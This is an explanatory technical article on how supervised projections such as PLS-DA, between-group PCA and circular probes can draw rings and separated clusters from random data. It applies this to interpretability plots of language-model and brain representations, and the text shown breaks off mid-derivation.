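# Label leakage in supervised projections of neural representations

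## What is a supervised projection, and how do labels leak into a picture?

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, and neuroscientists record brain activity in a similar form, with one number for each neuron or small volume of tissue. People can't visualize thousands of dimensions, so researchers project the data onto two or three axes and plot the result. Researchers fit a supervised projection using the labels of the points it will display, such as the months, object categories or dates they hope to find in the data. Label leakage happens when this fitting carries label information into the picture. When leakage is heavy, the plot shows the labels but little about the network or the brain.

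Some shapes appear in projections that don't use labels. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prompted Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, with "The month of the year is" followed by each month name. For each prompt, a layer of the model produces a vector of 2,304 numbers, called an activation. The data set therefore has n = 12 points in d = 2,304 dimensions, each labeled with its month. When projected onto the top principal components, the twelve points form a circle in calendar order, with December beside January.

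Principal component analysis (PCA) uses only the activations. It finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The researcher uses labels only to colour the finished plot, so they cannot bias the layout, as Zaharia, Potnis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Visualizing the geometry of labeled high-dimensional data with spheres*. Karkada and colleagues also trace the ring of months to how often the months occur together in text, rather than to the plotting method. That frequency depends only on the gap between two months, and they prove that for simple word-embedding models this symmetry makes the principal components sine and cosine waves of calendar position.

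Even PCA leaves one choice that labels can influence, namely which components to plot. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles of weekdays, months and years in the language model GPT-2 and plotted the components that showed each circle most clearly. These were usually the second and third, because the first tracked activation intensity. Choosing one pair from a handful of components lets labels influence the picture far less than fitting the axes to the labels does.

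A linear projection from d dimensions to two axes has 2 × d coefficients, or 4,608 for Gemma 2 2B. A method chooses these coefficients using only the fitted points, then applies the finished projection to the held-out points. Names of days or months leave very few points to hold out. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) could fit its weekday probe on only six examples, with the seventh kept for testing. Full sentences supply more points. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) wrote about 2,000 prompts around calendar dates, kept at most 500 activations per model and task, and fitted their plotted projections on half of the points. Even so, they had only about 250 fitted points for thousands of dimensions. Brain data also often have more dimensions than points.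 Zaharia and colleagues, for example, worked with 48 images and 320 measurements per brain region.

### How labels enter the fit

Supervised pictures are older than unsupervised ones. In their review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) date the first scatter plots from linear discriminant analysis to 1948, and the earliest two-dimensional PCA plot they could find to a 1960 study of 48 turtle shells. They explain that unsupervised methods try to preserve the structure of the data, while supervised methods look for a view that separates predefined classes, and that these aims may conflict when the classes do not drive the most prominent structure.

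| Method | How the labels enter | What the fit favours |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | They do not. | Directions of large variance |
| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | Labels sort the points into classes. The axes maximise the spread between classes relative to the spread within them. | Compact, separate classes |
| Partial least squares (PLS; PLS-DA for classes) | The axes maximise the covariance between projected activations and labels. | Positions that follow the label |
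| Between-group PCA | Labels define the groups. PCA runs on the group averages, and the individual points then go onto the resulting axes. | Distance between group averages |
| Linear probe | The label is the target of a regression or classifier, whose output serves as an axis. | Points at their label's value |
| Circular probe | Each label becomes an angle, and a regression maps activations to that place on a circle. | A ring in label order |
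| Supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS) | Labels determine an ideal shape, and a regression maps activations onto it. | The shape the researcher specified |
| Supervised UMAP (a nonlinear method that tries to keep neighbours together) | Labels weaken the links between neighbours of different classes before the layout begins. | One island per class |
| Label-guided contrastive encoder | Labels decide which pairs of points a neural network learns to place close together and which far apart. | Similar labels side by side |

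Researchers can limit how much the labels shape a projection, as Engels and colleagues did with their circular probe. To avoid overfitting, they first reduced the activations to the top five principal components. They then fitted a linear map from those five numbers to the cosine and sine of the label's angle. For weekdays, this map has ten coefficients, fitted to 49 prompts. A probe on the raw activations would have had thousands of coefficients for the same prompts, enough in principle to fit every target exactly.

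SMDS generalises the circular probe to any shape. For a ring of dates, Tiblias and colleagues write each date as a number between 0 and 1 and set the ideal distance between two dates to 2 sin(πδ), where δ is the fraction of the year that separates them by the shorter way round. Classical multidimensional scaling, which converts a table of distances into coordinates, then places the dates on a circle of radius one. A regression then finds the linear map that brings the activations as close as possible to those points. The activations are used only in this last step, after the ring has been built from the dates. Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that this step has "the same formulation as a linear probe". They judge the fit by its stress on held-out points, which is the normalised squared error between distances in the projection and those in the ideal shape.

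### Leakage in a picture and leakage in prediction

PLS makes the mechanism easy to see on paper. Take two classes, code their labels y as +1 and −1, and centre the activations x at zero. The first PLS axis then points along w = Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ, the sum of all fitted activations with their signs set by their labels. The position of fitted point i on that axis is

xᵢ·w = yᵢ‖xᵢ‖² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ yⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ).

The first term is the point's label times its squared length, and it pushes the point towards its own class's side of the plot whether or not the classes differ. Any real difference between the classes would appear in the sum over the other points. In random data that sum is noise, and the first term is about √(d/n) times the sum's typical size. A held-out point has no own-label term, because its label was not used to compute w.

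Ruiz-Perez, Guan and colleagues (2020) ran the experiment that this formula describes in *So you think you can PLS-DA?*. They drew random points, labelled them at random, and lowered the ratio of points to dimensions from 2:1 to 1:200. By the formula, the own-label term grows over that range from 0.7 to about 14 times the noise. In their plots, the two meaningless groups moved steadily apart as the ratio fell. But the cross-validated error, the fraction of mistakes on points left out of the fit, was 0.53, 0.53, 0.50 and 0.48 at the four ratios, no better than chance.

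Label leakage in a projection differs from what machine-learning researchers usually call leakage. In prediction, test-set leakage means that information about the test answers reaches the training procedure. This inflates the score, and a clean test set fixes the problem. Ruiz-Perez and colleagues' scores were not inflated, but the plots were still misleading. Training on labels is ordinary practice. It becomes a problem only when someone treats the arrangement of the fitted points as a discovery, because the labels partly determined that arrangement.

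The UMAP tutorial projects 70,000 small images of clothing in ten classes. Without labels, coats, shirts and pullovers overlap heavily. With labels, the classes separate cleanly, which the tutorial calls expected, since "we gave the algorithm all the class information". The two runs also use different numbers of neighbours, so labels may not account for the whole change. A third run fits the projection on the training images alone, then places the test images without their labels. Most land with their class, but some T-shirts end up among the shirts and some pullovers among the coats. The clean gaps between those garments in the fitted picture were therefore partly due to the labels.

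This kind of check fails in a later example on the same page, which fits supervised UMAP to galaxy images and then plots "testing data" as the best check of the method. The code creates the test array with the line `X_test = X_train`. In Python, both names then refer to the same array, so each test image overwrites a training image. The projection is therefore fitted to the test galaxies and their labels, and the final plot provides no evidence about new data.

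How much label information leaks depends on the method and on the proportions of the data. *Supervised Visualization for Data Exploration* (Rhodes and Wolf, 2020) criticises the many techniques that build labels directly into the objective they minimise, because these exaggerate the separation between classes. It proposes a gentler method that still uses labels.

### Why researchers use labels anyway

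PCA ranks directions by variance, and the property a researcher cares about may account for very little of it. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock times and seven days. Differences in clock time made up 99% of the variance along the first principal component. The ring of weekdays lay in the plane of the second and third components, so a plot of only the first two would have shown it edge-on.

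One extra component is easy to find by eye, but other cases are harder. In the 485,900 paragraphs from Simple English Wikipedia that de Bodt and colleagues examined, the first two principal components held 6.6% of the variance, so the other components could hold a lot of structure that no one would think to plot. Tiblias and colleagues, whose date prompts also vary in names and actions, object that PCA misses a subspace not aligned with the directions of greatest variance. Ruiz-Perez and colleagues constructed an extreme example in which the first principal component is the direction that separates two classes least, while PLS-DA picks the direction that separates them best.

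Labels do not always improve the search. When Ruiz-Perez and colleagues defined the classes by a linear rule on ten correlated variables hidden among noise, PCA identified those variables more reliably than PLS-DA, but PLS-DA was clearly better when the classes formed genuine clusters. The case for a supervised projection is therefore strongest when the signal is real but small, which is also when a viewer finds it hardest to tell from leakage.

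### Three claims that a plot may support

Authors use coloured scatter plots to support at least three claims. The weakest is that the classes are *decodable*, meaning that a rule fitted on some points recovers the labels of others. A stronger claim is that the classes are *clustered*, meaning that points of one class lie close together in the original d dimensions, with emptier space between classes. The third is that the classes are *shaped*, meaning that they form a particular arrangement, such as a line, a ring or the corners of a polytope.

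None of these guarantees the next. Karkada and colleagues found that the embeddings of years lie along a smooth curve from which a linear probe can decode the date, so the years are decodable and have a shape, but don't form separate clusters. Conversely, seven tight clusters at equal distances from one another have no order, so it would be wrong to describe them as a ring. Two classes reveal little about shape, because two clusters fit almost any candidate. When Tiblias and colleagues asked models about warm and cold months, six of their seven candidate shapes received exactly the same score on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

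Weekdays show why the distinction matters. Engels and colleagues reported that "very early" and "very late" move a weekday's activation towards the day before and the day after, which suggests a continuous ring of time. Gupta and colleagues measured this movement and found that clock times shifted the angle by at most 6.3°, whereas neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it about as much as clock times did. They then took 49,678 excerpts of web text ending in a weekday, fitted the weekday plane on a third of them and examined the rest. The held-out activations fell into seven clusters with little between them. The clusters form a circle in calendar order, but the line that a plotting program draws to connect them passes through regions where activations from ordinary text do not seem to fall.

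No projection can show whether a network *uses* such a shape. GPT-2 has the rings, yet Engels and colleagues found that it answered only 8 of 49 weekday sums correctly.

Leakage weakens some of the three claims more than others. In their usual form, LDA, between-group PCA and supervised UMAP treat labels as unordered categories, with no information that February follows January. Tight groups of fitted points in their plots are weak evidence of clustering, because the fit favours separation. Calendar order around a ring is stronger evidence, because twelve classes have 19,958,400 distinct circular orders, ignoring rotation and reflection, and the labels do not favour any of them. Seven weekdays have only 360. A circular probe or a circular SMDS fit, however, has the order built into its target, so it is optimised to produce a neat ring of fitted points in calendar order from any data.

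## How can a linear map draw a perfect ring from random data?

A linear map combined with a shift can move any three points in a plane to any three positions, provided the points do not lie on one line. Those three placements determine the map, so they also determine where any fourth point goes. In three dimensions the limit is four points, and in d dimensions it is d + 1. In a network layer with 2,048 dimensions, a researcher can therefore place up to 2,049 activations anywhere on a two-dimensional plot, including in a ring in calendar order.

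### Why every labelling fits

Write the activations as a table X with n rows and d columns, after subtracting the average activation from every row. A circular probe gives a point with month number m the target (cos 2πm/12, sin 2πm/12), which lies on a circle of radius one. The targets form a second table, Y, with n rows and two columns. A map W, with d rows and two columns, draws a perfect ring if

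XW = Y.

For each axis, this is a system of n equations, one per point, in d unknown coefficients. It has a solution for every Y when the rows of X are linearly independent, that is, when no activation is a weighted sum of the others. Centring adds one harmless dependence by making the rows of X sum to zero, so each column of Y must also sum to zero. The columns do if every month has the same number of points. Otherwise, the software shifts the whole picture by the average target.

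Random points meet this condition whenever n is at most d. Any n − 1 of them span a flat subspace with fewer than d dimensions, and the remaining point has zero probability of landing in it.

The argument doesn't depend on what Y contains. There are about 10²⁵⁹ ways to assign twelve month names to 240 points, and each of them yields a perfect ring. Y could also trace a spiral or any other shape. The points don't have to be Gaussian noise (independent draws from a bell curve) either. A linear map can fit real activations to any target exactly, as long as the activations are linearly independent. A repeated prompt breaks this condition because it gives the same activation twice, and no map can send one activation to two places.

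### A worked example with 240 points

Suppose we have 240 points, each a list of 2,048 independent draws from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance one, and we assign each of the twelve month names to twenty points at random. These proportions resemble those of the date plots by Tiblias and colleagues, who fitted about 250 points. The fit puts all 240 points exactly on the circle. Since there are only twelve targets, the twenty points for each month coincide, and the plot shows twelve dots arranged like the numerals on a clock face.

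Held-out points from the same Gaussian don't fall on the ring. A held-out point x has position x·w on an axis w, and for this kind of noise the variance of x·w is the squared length of w. Their spread along the axis therefore depends on how long w had to be to fit the targets.

With fewer points than dimensions, infinitely many maps fit perfectly, and standard least-squares software returns the one with the smallest coefficients. If y is the column of cosine targets, the squared length of that map's first axis is

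‖w‖² = yᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

The table XXᵀ contains the inner products between the points. Random points in 2,048 dimensions have squared lengths near 2,048 and are almost perpendicular to one another, so XXᵀ is roughly 2,048 times the identity matrix. The squared cosines of the 240 targets sum to 120, which gives a first estimate of 120/2,048 = 0.059. But the points overlap slightly, and the axis must be a little longer to undo the overlaps. For Gaussian data the exact average is

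‖y‖²/(d − n − 1) = 120/(2,048 − 240 − 1) = 0.066.

This calculation leaves out the centring, which changes the result by less than half a percent. The sine axis has the same variance, so the root-mean-square distance of held-out points from the centre is √(2 × 0.066), or about 0.36. The points form a round blob in the middle of the ring, and fewer than one in a thousand fall outside it. A held-out point labelled "January" is no more likely to land near the January dot than near the July dot.

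With n fitted points, the blob of held-out points has a root-mean-square radius of √(n/(d − n − 1)), which grows as n approaches d. With 1,024 fitted points the blob is as wide as the ring, and with 2,000 its radius is about 6.5, so most held-out points lie far outside the ring. The fitted ring looks equally perfect in all these cases. The blob grows because the fitted points come closer to being linearly dependent as n nears d, so the map needs very large coefficients to send them to unrelated targets.

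### Why a small ridge penalty does not help

Researchers often add a ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients, to reduce overfitting. Tiblias and colleagues use one to make their projections more robust, and set it to 0.1 in all their experiments. In the fit, the penalty multiplies the targets' component along each eigenvector of XXᵀ by λ/(λ + 0.1), where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. For 240 Gaussian points in 2,048 dimensions, the eigenvalues lie between about (√2,048 − √240)² = 886 and (√2,048 + √240)² = 3,690. Every factor is therefore above 0.9998, and the typical fitted point moves inward by about one part in 18,000. Shrinking this ring by half would require a penalty of around 2,000.

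The effect of a penalty depends on the units of the activations. If each coordinate had a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 1, all the eigenvalues would be 10,000 times smaller, and the same penalty of 0.1 would shrink the ring by about a third. Readers can therefore tell little about overfitting from a penalty of 0.1 unless they know the scale of the data. Even a strong penalty mostly makes the ring smaller, which is hard to notice once a plotting program has rescaled the axes.

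### More points than dimensions

Once n exceeds d + 1, a linear map can no longer fit every set of targets exactly, so least squares finds the closest fit. The n cosine targets form a vector in n-dimensional space, and the fitted values must lie in the d-dimensional subspace spanned by the columns of X. On average, a random subspace of that size captures a fraction d/n of the squared length of an unrelated vector. Even random labels therefore give a training R² of about d/n, where R² is the share of the targets' variance that the fit reproduces. With 4,096 points in 2,048 dimensions, R² is about 0.5, and it falls between 0.48 and 0.52 in about 19 draws out of 20.

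Engels and colleagues reduced this risk by fitting their weekday probe on only five principal components. By the same rule, shuffling the weekdays among their 49 prompts would give an expected training R² of about 5/48, or 0.10, compared with 1 on the raw activations.

The rule also determines where the fitted points go. In least squares, the fitted position of point i is

ŷᵢ = hᵢyᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ hᵢⱼyⱼ.

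Statisticians call the coefficient hᵢ the leverage of the point. It measures how far the fitted position moves when the point's own target moves by one unit. The n leverages sum to the number of dimensions the fit can use, so their average is d/n if n is larger than d. When n is at most d and the points are linearly independent, every leverage is 1 and each point lands on its own target. The first term, which contains hᵢ, is the counterpart of the own-label term in PLS. The sum over the other points is noise if the labels are random.

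With 4,096 points, each fitted point scatters around a position halfway from the centre to its target. The scatter has a root-mean-square size of √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, which equals the radius of the ring formed by these halfway positions. About one fitted point in thirteen lands on the opposite side of the centre from its target. The hole in the middle of the ring closes at n = 4,096. For smaller n, the cloud of fitted points is thinner at the centre, and for larger n it is densest there. A plot of all 4,096 points would show a single round blob, with the colours changing gradually around it.

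Suppose the researcher plots only the twelve class averages. Each is the mean of about 341 points, which reduces the scatter from 0.5 to about 0.03. The averages form a clean ring of radius 0.5, with neighbouring months 0.26 apart and in calendar order, even though the months were assigned at random. Held-out points projected with the same map have a root-mean-square radius of 1.0, but their class averages all lie near the centre.

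The table gives the corresponding values for other numbers of points, again for random months in 2,048 dimensions and without a ridge penalty. All distances are relative to a target ring of radius one.

| Fitted points (n) | Radius of the ring of fitted averages | Scatter of fitted points around their average | Distance of held-out points from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
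| 1,024 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0 | 6.5 |
| 4,096 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 20,480 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 204,800 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

More data shrinks the ring of averages but does not blur it. With 204,800 points, the ring's radius is only 0.01, but the averages miss their places on it by only about a thirteenth of that radius. Both the radius and the error of the averages fall in proportion to 1/n, so the ratio of radius to error levels off at √(d/12), which is about 13 for 2,048 dimensions. If the plot has no scale, or the axes adjust to the data, the ring looks almost as neat as it did with 4,096 points. Printing the training R² of 0.01 next to the plot would reveal the problem.

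### Twelve averages can take any order

A plot of class averages has one point per class, so the map has to fit only 12 points, however many activations went into the averages. After centring, 12 averages of random data span eleven dimensions, so a linear map from a space of eleven or more dimensions can place them exactly where the researcher wants.

With January fixed at the top, the other eleven months can be arranged in 11! ways, and halving that number for mirror images gives the 19,958,400 circular orders. For each order, some linear map draws the same twelve averages as a perfect ring. A linear map can put the averages of twelve real, well-separated classes in a false order as easily as it can averages of noise.

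A supervised map could also have drawn the twelve month activations of Karkada and colleagues in any of these orders, whereas PCA uses no labels. A map needs six dimensions to draw all 360 orders of the seven weekdays exactly, one more than Engels and colleagues kept.

### Cover's theorem on separating random labels

A plot can look convincing without placing every point on a target, as long as it puts one class on the left and the other on the right. With random labels, this is possible for about twice as many points as exact placement allows. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, showed that a family of surfaces with d adjustable parameters can separate about 2d random points.

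The result comes from counting. Suppose that n points lie in general position in d dimensions, which here means that any d of them are linearly independent. There are 2ⁿ ways to divide them into two labelled classes. The number of divisions that a flat surface through the origin can separate is

C(n, d) = 2 Σₖ₌₀ᵈ⁻¹ (n−1 choose k).

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. For some separable divisions of the existing points, a separating surface can pass exactly through the new point. A slight tilt then puts the new point in either class, so one old division becomes two. All other separable divisions allow only one class for the new point. Forcing the surface through a given point uses up one dimension, so the number of divisions that double is C(n, d − 1), and

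C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1).

Repeating this step down to a single point, which can belong to either class, gives the formula. The counting argument predates Cover, whose name it usually carries. In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964), Cover credits several earlier authors and traces their proofs to the mathematician Schläfli.

The share of separable divisions, C(n, d)/2ⁿ, equals the probability of getting fewer than d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. The share is 1 for n up to d and exactly one half at n = 2d. In high dimensions, it drops sharply around n = 2d. With 2,048 dimensions, a flat surface can separate more than 99.9% of random two-class labellings of 3,900 points, but fewer than 0.1% of labellings of 4,300. Letting the surface miss the origin adds one parameter and changes these figures only slightly.

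At 4,096 points, where least squares reaches an R² of 0.5 on random labels, half of all two-class labellings are therefore perfectly separable. Least squares usually misses the separating direction and leaves about 16% of the points on the wrong side, because it minimizes the squared distance between points and their targets, not the number of points on the wrong side. A support vector machine, which fits a boundary with a clear margin on both sides, would find a perfect split whenever one exists. A plot of its output would then show two perfectly separated groups, even though the classes do not differ in the data.

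Cover's 1964 report also defines a new point as ambiguous if some of the surfaces that separate the fitted points put it in one class and others put it in the other. When n is at most d, every new point is ambiguous. In high dimensions, nearly all new points remain ambiguous until n reaches about 2d, and beyond that the ambiguous share is d/(n − d), which is a half at n = 3d and a tenth at n = 11d. These figures apply to random labels. If the classes form separate groups, new points will tend to fall on the correct side even when other separating surfaces could have misplaced them.

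### Which shapes can appear without labels?

In all these examples, the labels determined in advance where each point should go. Statisticians have also studied which shapes a search can find in noise without labels. In this kind of search, called projection pursuit, a program tries many projections and keeps those that look most interesting, which usually means least Gaussian.

Diaconis and Freedman (1984) proved in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* that, under suitable conditions, most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian. *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (2011) covers a broader class of data, whose typical projections resemble a mixture of round Gaussian clouds with the same centre but different widths. Such a mixture is always densest in the middle, so a randomly chosen pair of axes would not normally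 show a hollow ring, even if the data contain one. Finding a ring therefore takes a search, which raises the question of how often a search would produce one from data that contain none.

Whether a linear map can do this depends on the ratio of points (n) to dimensions (d). Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, analysed Gaussian noise as both n and d grow. If d grows much faster than n, some projection approximates any given distribution. If n grows much faster than d, every projection is approximately Gaussian. In between, some non-Gaussian shapes are possible and others are not. They also found that projections using only a few of the d variables are all approximately Gaussian, so a researcher can avoid many false shapes by limiting the map to a few variables.

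Montanari and Zhou (2022), in *Overparametrized linear dimensionality reductions*, restate one of these results as an explicit bound. When n is at most d and the axis has length one, noise can produce any one-dimensional distribution whose mean squared value is at most d/n − 1. For 240 points in 2,048 dimensions, the limit is 7.5. If we rescale the axes in the worked example to length one, held-out points have variance 1 on each axis and the fitted ring has variance 0.5/0.066, also about 7.5. So assigning labels at random and then fitting by least squares already produces a ring about as large as this bound guarantees.

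When the number of points n exceeds the number of dimensions d, projections can take a much narrower range of shapes. Montanari and Zhou measure the distance between two distributions as the root-mean-square distance that points must move to turn one into the other. They prove that no one-dimensional projection of Gaussian noise is further than √(d/n) from a standard Gaussian. The projection onto the first principal component reaches this limit, but it is still a bell curve, widened to a standard deviation of 1 + √(d/n). So PCA on pure noise exaggerates the spread of the data but doesn't produce a ring or clusters.

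Another of their theorems gives sharp limits for exact shapes in a plane. In large samples of Gaussian noise, no projection to two axes puts the points on a smooth curve such as a circle once n exceeds 2d. If the points must collapse onto a few separate spots, the limit is n = d. Counting equations gives the same limits, because a map to two axes has 2d coefficients. A point on a circle must satisfy one equation, since only its distance from the centre matters, while a point at a particular spot must satisfy two. The limits apply to individual points, so they do not rule out a ring of twelve averages at any sample size. Blurred shapes also remain possible beyond these limits, and Bickel and colleagues proved that some mixtures of Gaussian noise and another distribution can still appear when n exceeds d.

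A projection may exist and still be very hard to find. Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026), in *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, determine exactly which one-dimensional distributions a large class of algorithms can find in Gaussian noise. The class covers algorithms whose output changes only moderately when the data change slightly, including many gradient-based methods. In their view, a projection suggests real structure only if these algorithms could not have found its distribution in noise. They note that the search is difficult partly because it is not convex, so an algorithm can get stuck far from the best solution. Labels remove this difficulty by giving every point a target, which leaves only a system of linear equations to solve. An ordinary laptop can do this for 240 points in a fraction of a second.

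## Why do random groups fall into tight, separate clusters?

Between-group PCA reliably produces separate clusters from random numbers, even though it uses the labels only to compute the group averages that set its axes. It looks safer than fitting a ring, which assigns a target to each point. It became popular in biology for comparing the shapes of skulls and jaws. Cardini, O'Higgins and Rohlf (2019), in *Seeing distinct groups where there are none*, explain that it still runs when there are more measurements than specimens, whereas LDA breaks down.

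### Three random groups form a triangle

This example uses 30 points, each a list of 300 independent draws from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance one. The first ten points are group A, the next ten are group B and the last ten are group C, so the groups differ only by chance.

Averaging ten points reduces the variance of each coordinate from 1 to 0.1, so the difference between two group averages has variance 0.2 per coordinate. Over 300 coordinates, the squared distance between two averages is about 60, so the distance is about 7.7. This distance varies by only about 4% from one pair of groups to another because it is the combined result of many small contributions, so three group averages form a nearly equilateral triangle.

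Three points always lie in a plane, and PCA on the three group averages finds that plane. The plot therefore shows the triangle formed by the averages at full size, but it hides most of the scatter within the groups. In the original space, each point is about 16 units from its group average, twice the distance between the averages. That scatter is spread evenly over 300 directions, and the plot shows only two of them. Along each plotted axis, the points of a group have a standard deviation of about 1. The groups therefore appear as three round clouds with centres 7.7 standard deviations apart, and a point almost never lands closer to another group's average than to its own.

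The eigenvalues show the same distortion. The variance of the three averages along each axis is about d/n, here 300/30 = 10, while the variance within groups is about 1. Along an axis chosen without the labels, the averages would have a variance of only about 0.1. The two eigenvalues are also nearly equal, typically about 10.7 and 9.3, so the triangle has no preferred orientation and appears at a different angle in every simulation.

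The averages of four groups form a nearly regular tetrahedron, which takes three axes to display. A two-axis plot may show it as a rough square or as a triangle with one cluster in the middle, depending on the angle. More groups form the higher-dimensional equivalents, so noise alone can produce regular polytopes like those researchers have reported in language models.

There are nearly a trillion ways to divide 30 points into three groups of ten, and practically all of them give the same triangle with different points at its corners. This is possible because the points are almost equally far apart. In the example, any two are 24.5 units apart, give or take 1. Ahn (2006), in *High Dimension, Low Sample Size Data Analysis*, showed that a fixed number of points approaches a regular simplex, in which all distances are equal, as the number of dimensions grows. The result holds for a wide range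 of distributions, as long as no small set of directions dominates the variance. In a regular simplex no grouping is more natural than another, so the labels alone determine which points end up together.

Noise can also distort a real pattern. Suppose the true centres of the three groups lie at equal intervals on a straight line. The middle group's average should fall halfway between the other two. With 300 variables and groups of ten, chance moves it about 6.7 standard deviations away from that midpoint, in a direction unrelated to the line. Between-group PCA includes this displacement in its plane, so the plot shows three tight clusters in their true order, but on an arch produced by noise.

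### How far apart are two random groups?

With two groups, between-group PCA has a single axis, which runs through both averages. If each group has m points, the difference between the averages has variance 2/m in each of the d coordinates, so its length is about √(2d/m). The points scatter around their averages with a standard deviation of 1 along this axis. The gap between the groups, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

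gap ≈ √(2d/m).

For two random groups of m = 100 points each in d = 4,096 dimensions, the gap is about 9 standard deviations. Along a direction chosen before looking at the labels, it would typically be √(2/m), or 0.14. Using the labels to choose the axis multiplies the gap by √d, or 64. Reducing the gap to one standard deviation would take 8,192 points per group.

Other linear methods also separate random groups. In *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2013) drew two samples of 50 points from the same Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions. The samples separated clearly when projected onto the direction found by distance weighted discrimination, a linear classifier similar to a support vector machine. When they reassigned the labels at random and retrained the classifier, the new groups separated about as well. At these sizes, the formula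 gives a gap of 6.3 standard deviations along the difference of averages.

For two groups of equal size, the first PLS axis is exactly the difference of averages, because it adds up the points of one class and subtracts those of the other. The formula therefore also predicts the gap in a PLS-DA plot. With n = 2m points in total, it becomes 2√(d/n). For the four ratios of points to dimensions that Ruiz-Perez and colleagues tested on random classes, the predictions are as follows:

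| Points : dimensions | Predicted gap on the first axis (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 2:1 | 1.4 |
| 1:2 | 2.8 |
| 1:20 | 8.9 |
| 1:200 | 28 |

The predicted gap grows twentyfold over this range, while their cross-validated error stayed close to one half. Ruiz-Perez and colleagues report that PLS-DA readily finds a perfect split by chance once there are at least twice as many dimensions as points. At that ratio, the formula puts about 8% of the points on the wrong side of the first axis, so a perfect split would usually need more axes, but with 20 dimensions per point the first axis is enough.

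These ratios are not extreme for biology. The same paper mentions data sets with 50 samples and 50,000 genes, for which the predicted gap is 63 standard deviations. *Integrated Chemometrics and Statistics to Drive Successful Proteomics Biomarker Discovery*, a review of methods for protein data, warns that PLS-DA plots make classes look more separable than they are, because the method enlarges chance correlations.

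### More measurements make the illusion stronger

Cardini and colleagues studied how the false clusters depend on the number of variables. They divided 120 simulated specimens into three groups of 40 and ran between-group PCA with 12, 120 and 360 variables. With independent variables, the groups moved steadily apart as the number of variables rose. The same happened, though less strongly, when they gave the variables the correlations of real skull measurements from vervet monkeys.

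To measure separation in further experiments, they calculated the proportion of points in one group that lie closer to another group's average than to their own group's, then averaged this proportion over all pairs of groups. The index is 0 when the groups are completely separate and approaches 0.5 when they coincide. They had first considered measuring the overlap between the groups' outlines, but that overlap shrinks in high dimensions even without between-group PCA.

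They also derived the share of the plotted variance that lies between groups. For independent variables and g groups of m points each, it is

d / (d + g(m − 1)).

In 10,000 simulations with 80 variables and three groups of ten, this share averaged 0.747, compared with a predicted 0.748. The next table applies their formula to the three data sets of 120 specimens and includes the gap and overlap index calculated from √(2d/m).

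| Variables (d) | Share between groups, all dimensions | Share between groups, in the plot | Gap (standard deviations) | Overlap index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.7% | 9% | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 120 | 1.7% | 51% | 2.4 | 0.11 |
| 360 | 1.7% | 75% | 4.2 | 0.02 |

In the full space, the labels account for 1.7% of the variance regardless of the number of variables, the amount expected by chance for three groups of 40. The plot keeps all of the variation between the group averages but only two dimensions of the variation within groups. Each added variable pushes the averages further apart and adds scatter within groups that the plot doesn't show.

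Farnell (2022), in *An Exploration of Pathologies of Multilevel Principal Components Analysis in Statistical Models*, repeated the experiment with 300 independent variables and three groups, and found that the false differences shrank as the groups grew. Farnell suggests, as a rule of thumb, that every group should have at least as many points as there are variables. Following this rule removes the appearance of separate clusters but not the bias. When m equals d, the averages of two groups are still √2 (about 1.4) standard deviations apart, and about 24% of the points lie closer to the other group's average. A plot of the averages alone would still show a neat triangle, because the distances between them remain nearly equal.

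### The smallest group goes to the end of an axis

So far, all the groups have been the same size. The average of m random points lies about √(d/m) from the true centre, so the averages of smaller groups lie farther out. With 300 variables and random groups of 90, 30 and 10 points, these distances are about 1.8, 3.2 and 5.5. Standard between-group PCA weights each average equally, so its first axis mainly separates the group of ten from the other two.

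A class with few examples would appear at the far end of the plot only because it has so few, but a researcher might conclude that it is the most distinctive class. When several classes are small, the smallest tends to dominate the first axis and the next smallest the second.

Farnell tested this by keeping one group at ten points while increasing the other two to 300. The small group remained an outlier throughout. Weighting each group by its size corrected the eigenvalues but did not bring the small group back to the others, because three averages define one plane, and the weighted and unweighted versions of the method both plot that plane. Weighting can therefore rotate or shift the picture but can't change the distances in it. Reducing every group to the size of the smallest removes the bias towards small groups, but it also discards data and widens the false gaps between the rest.

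### Correlated activations have fewer effective dimensions

Real activations do not vary equally in all directions. If λ₁, …, λ_d are the eigenvalues of their covariance, the squared distance between two random group averages is about (2/m)Σλᵢ. The difference between the averages tends to lie along directions of large variance, where the individual points also scatter widely. The variance of the points along it is about Σλᵢ²/Σλᵢ. Dividing the squared distance by this variance gives

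gap² ≈ (2/m) × (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ².

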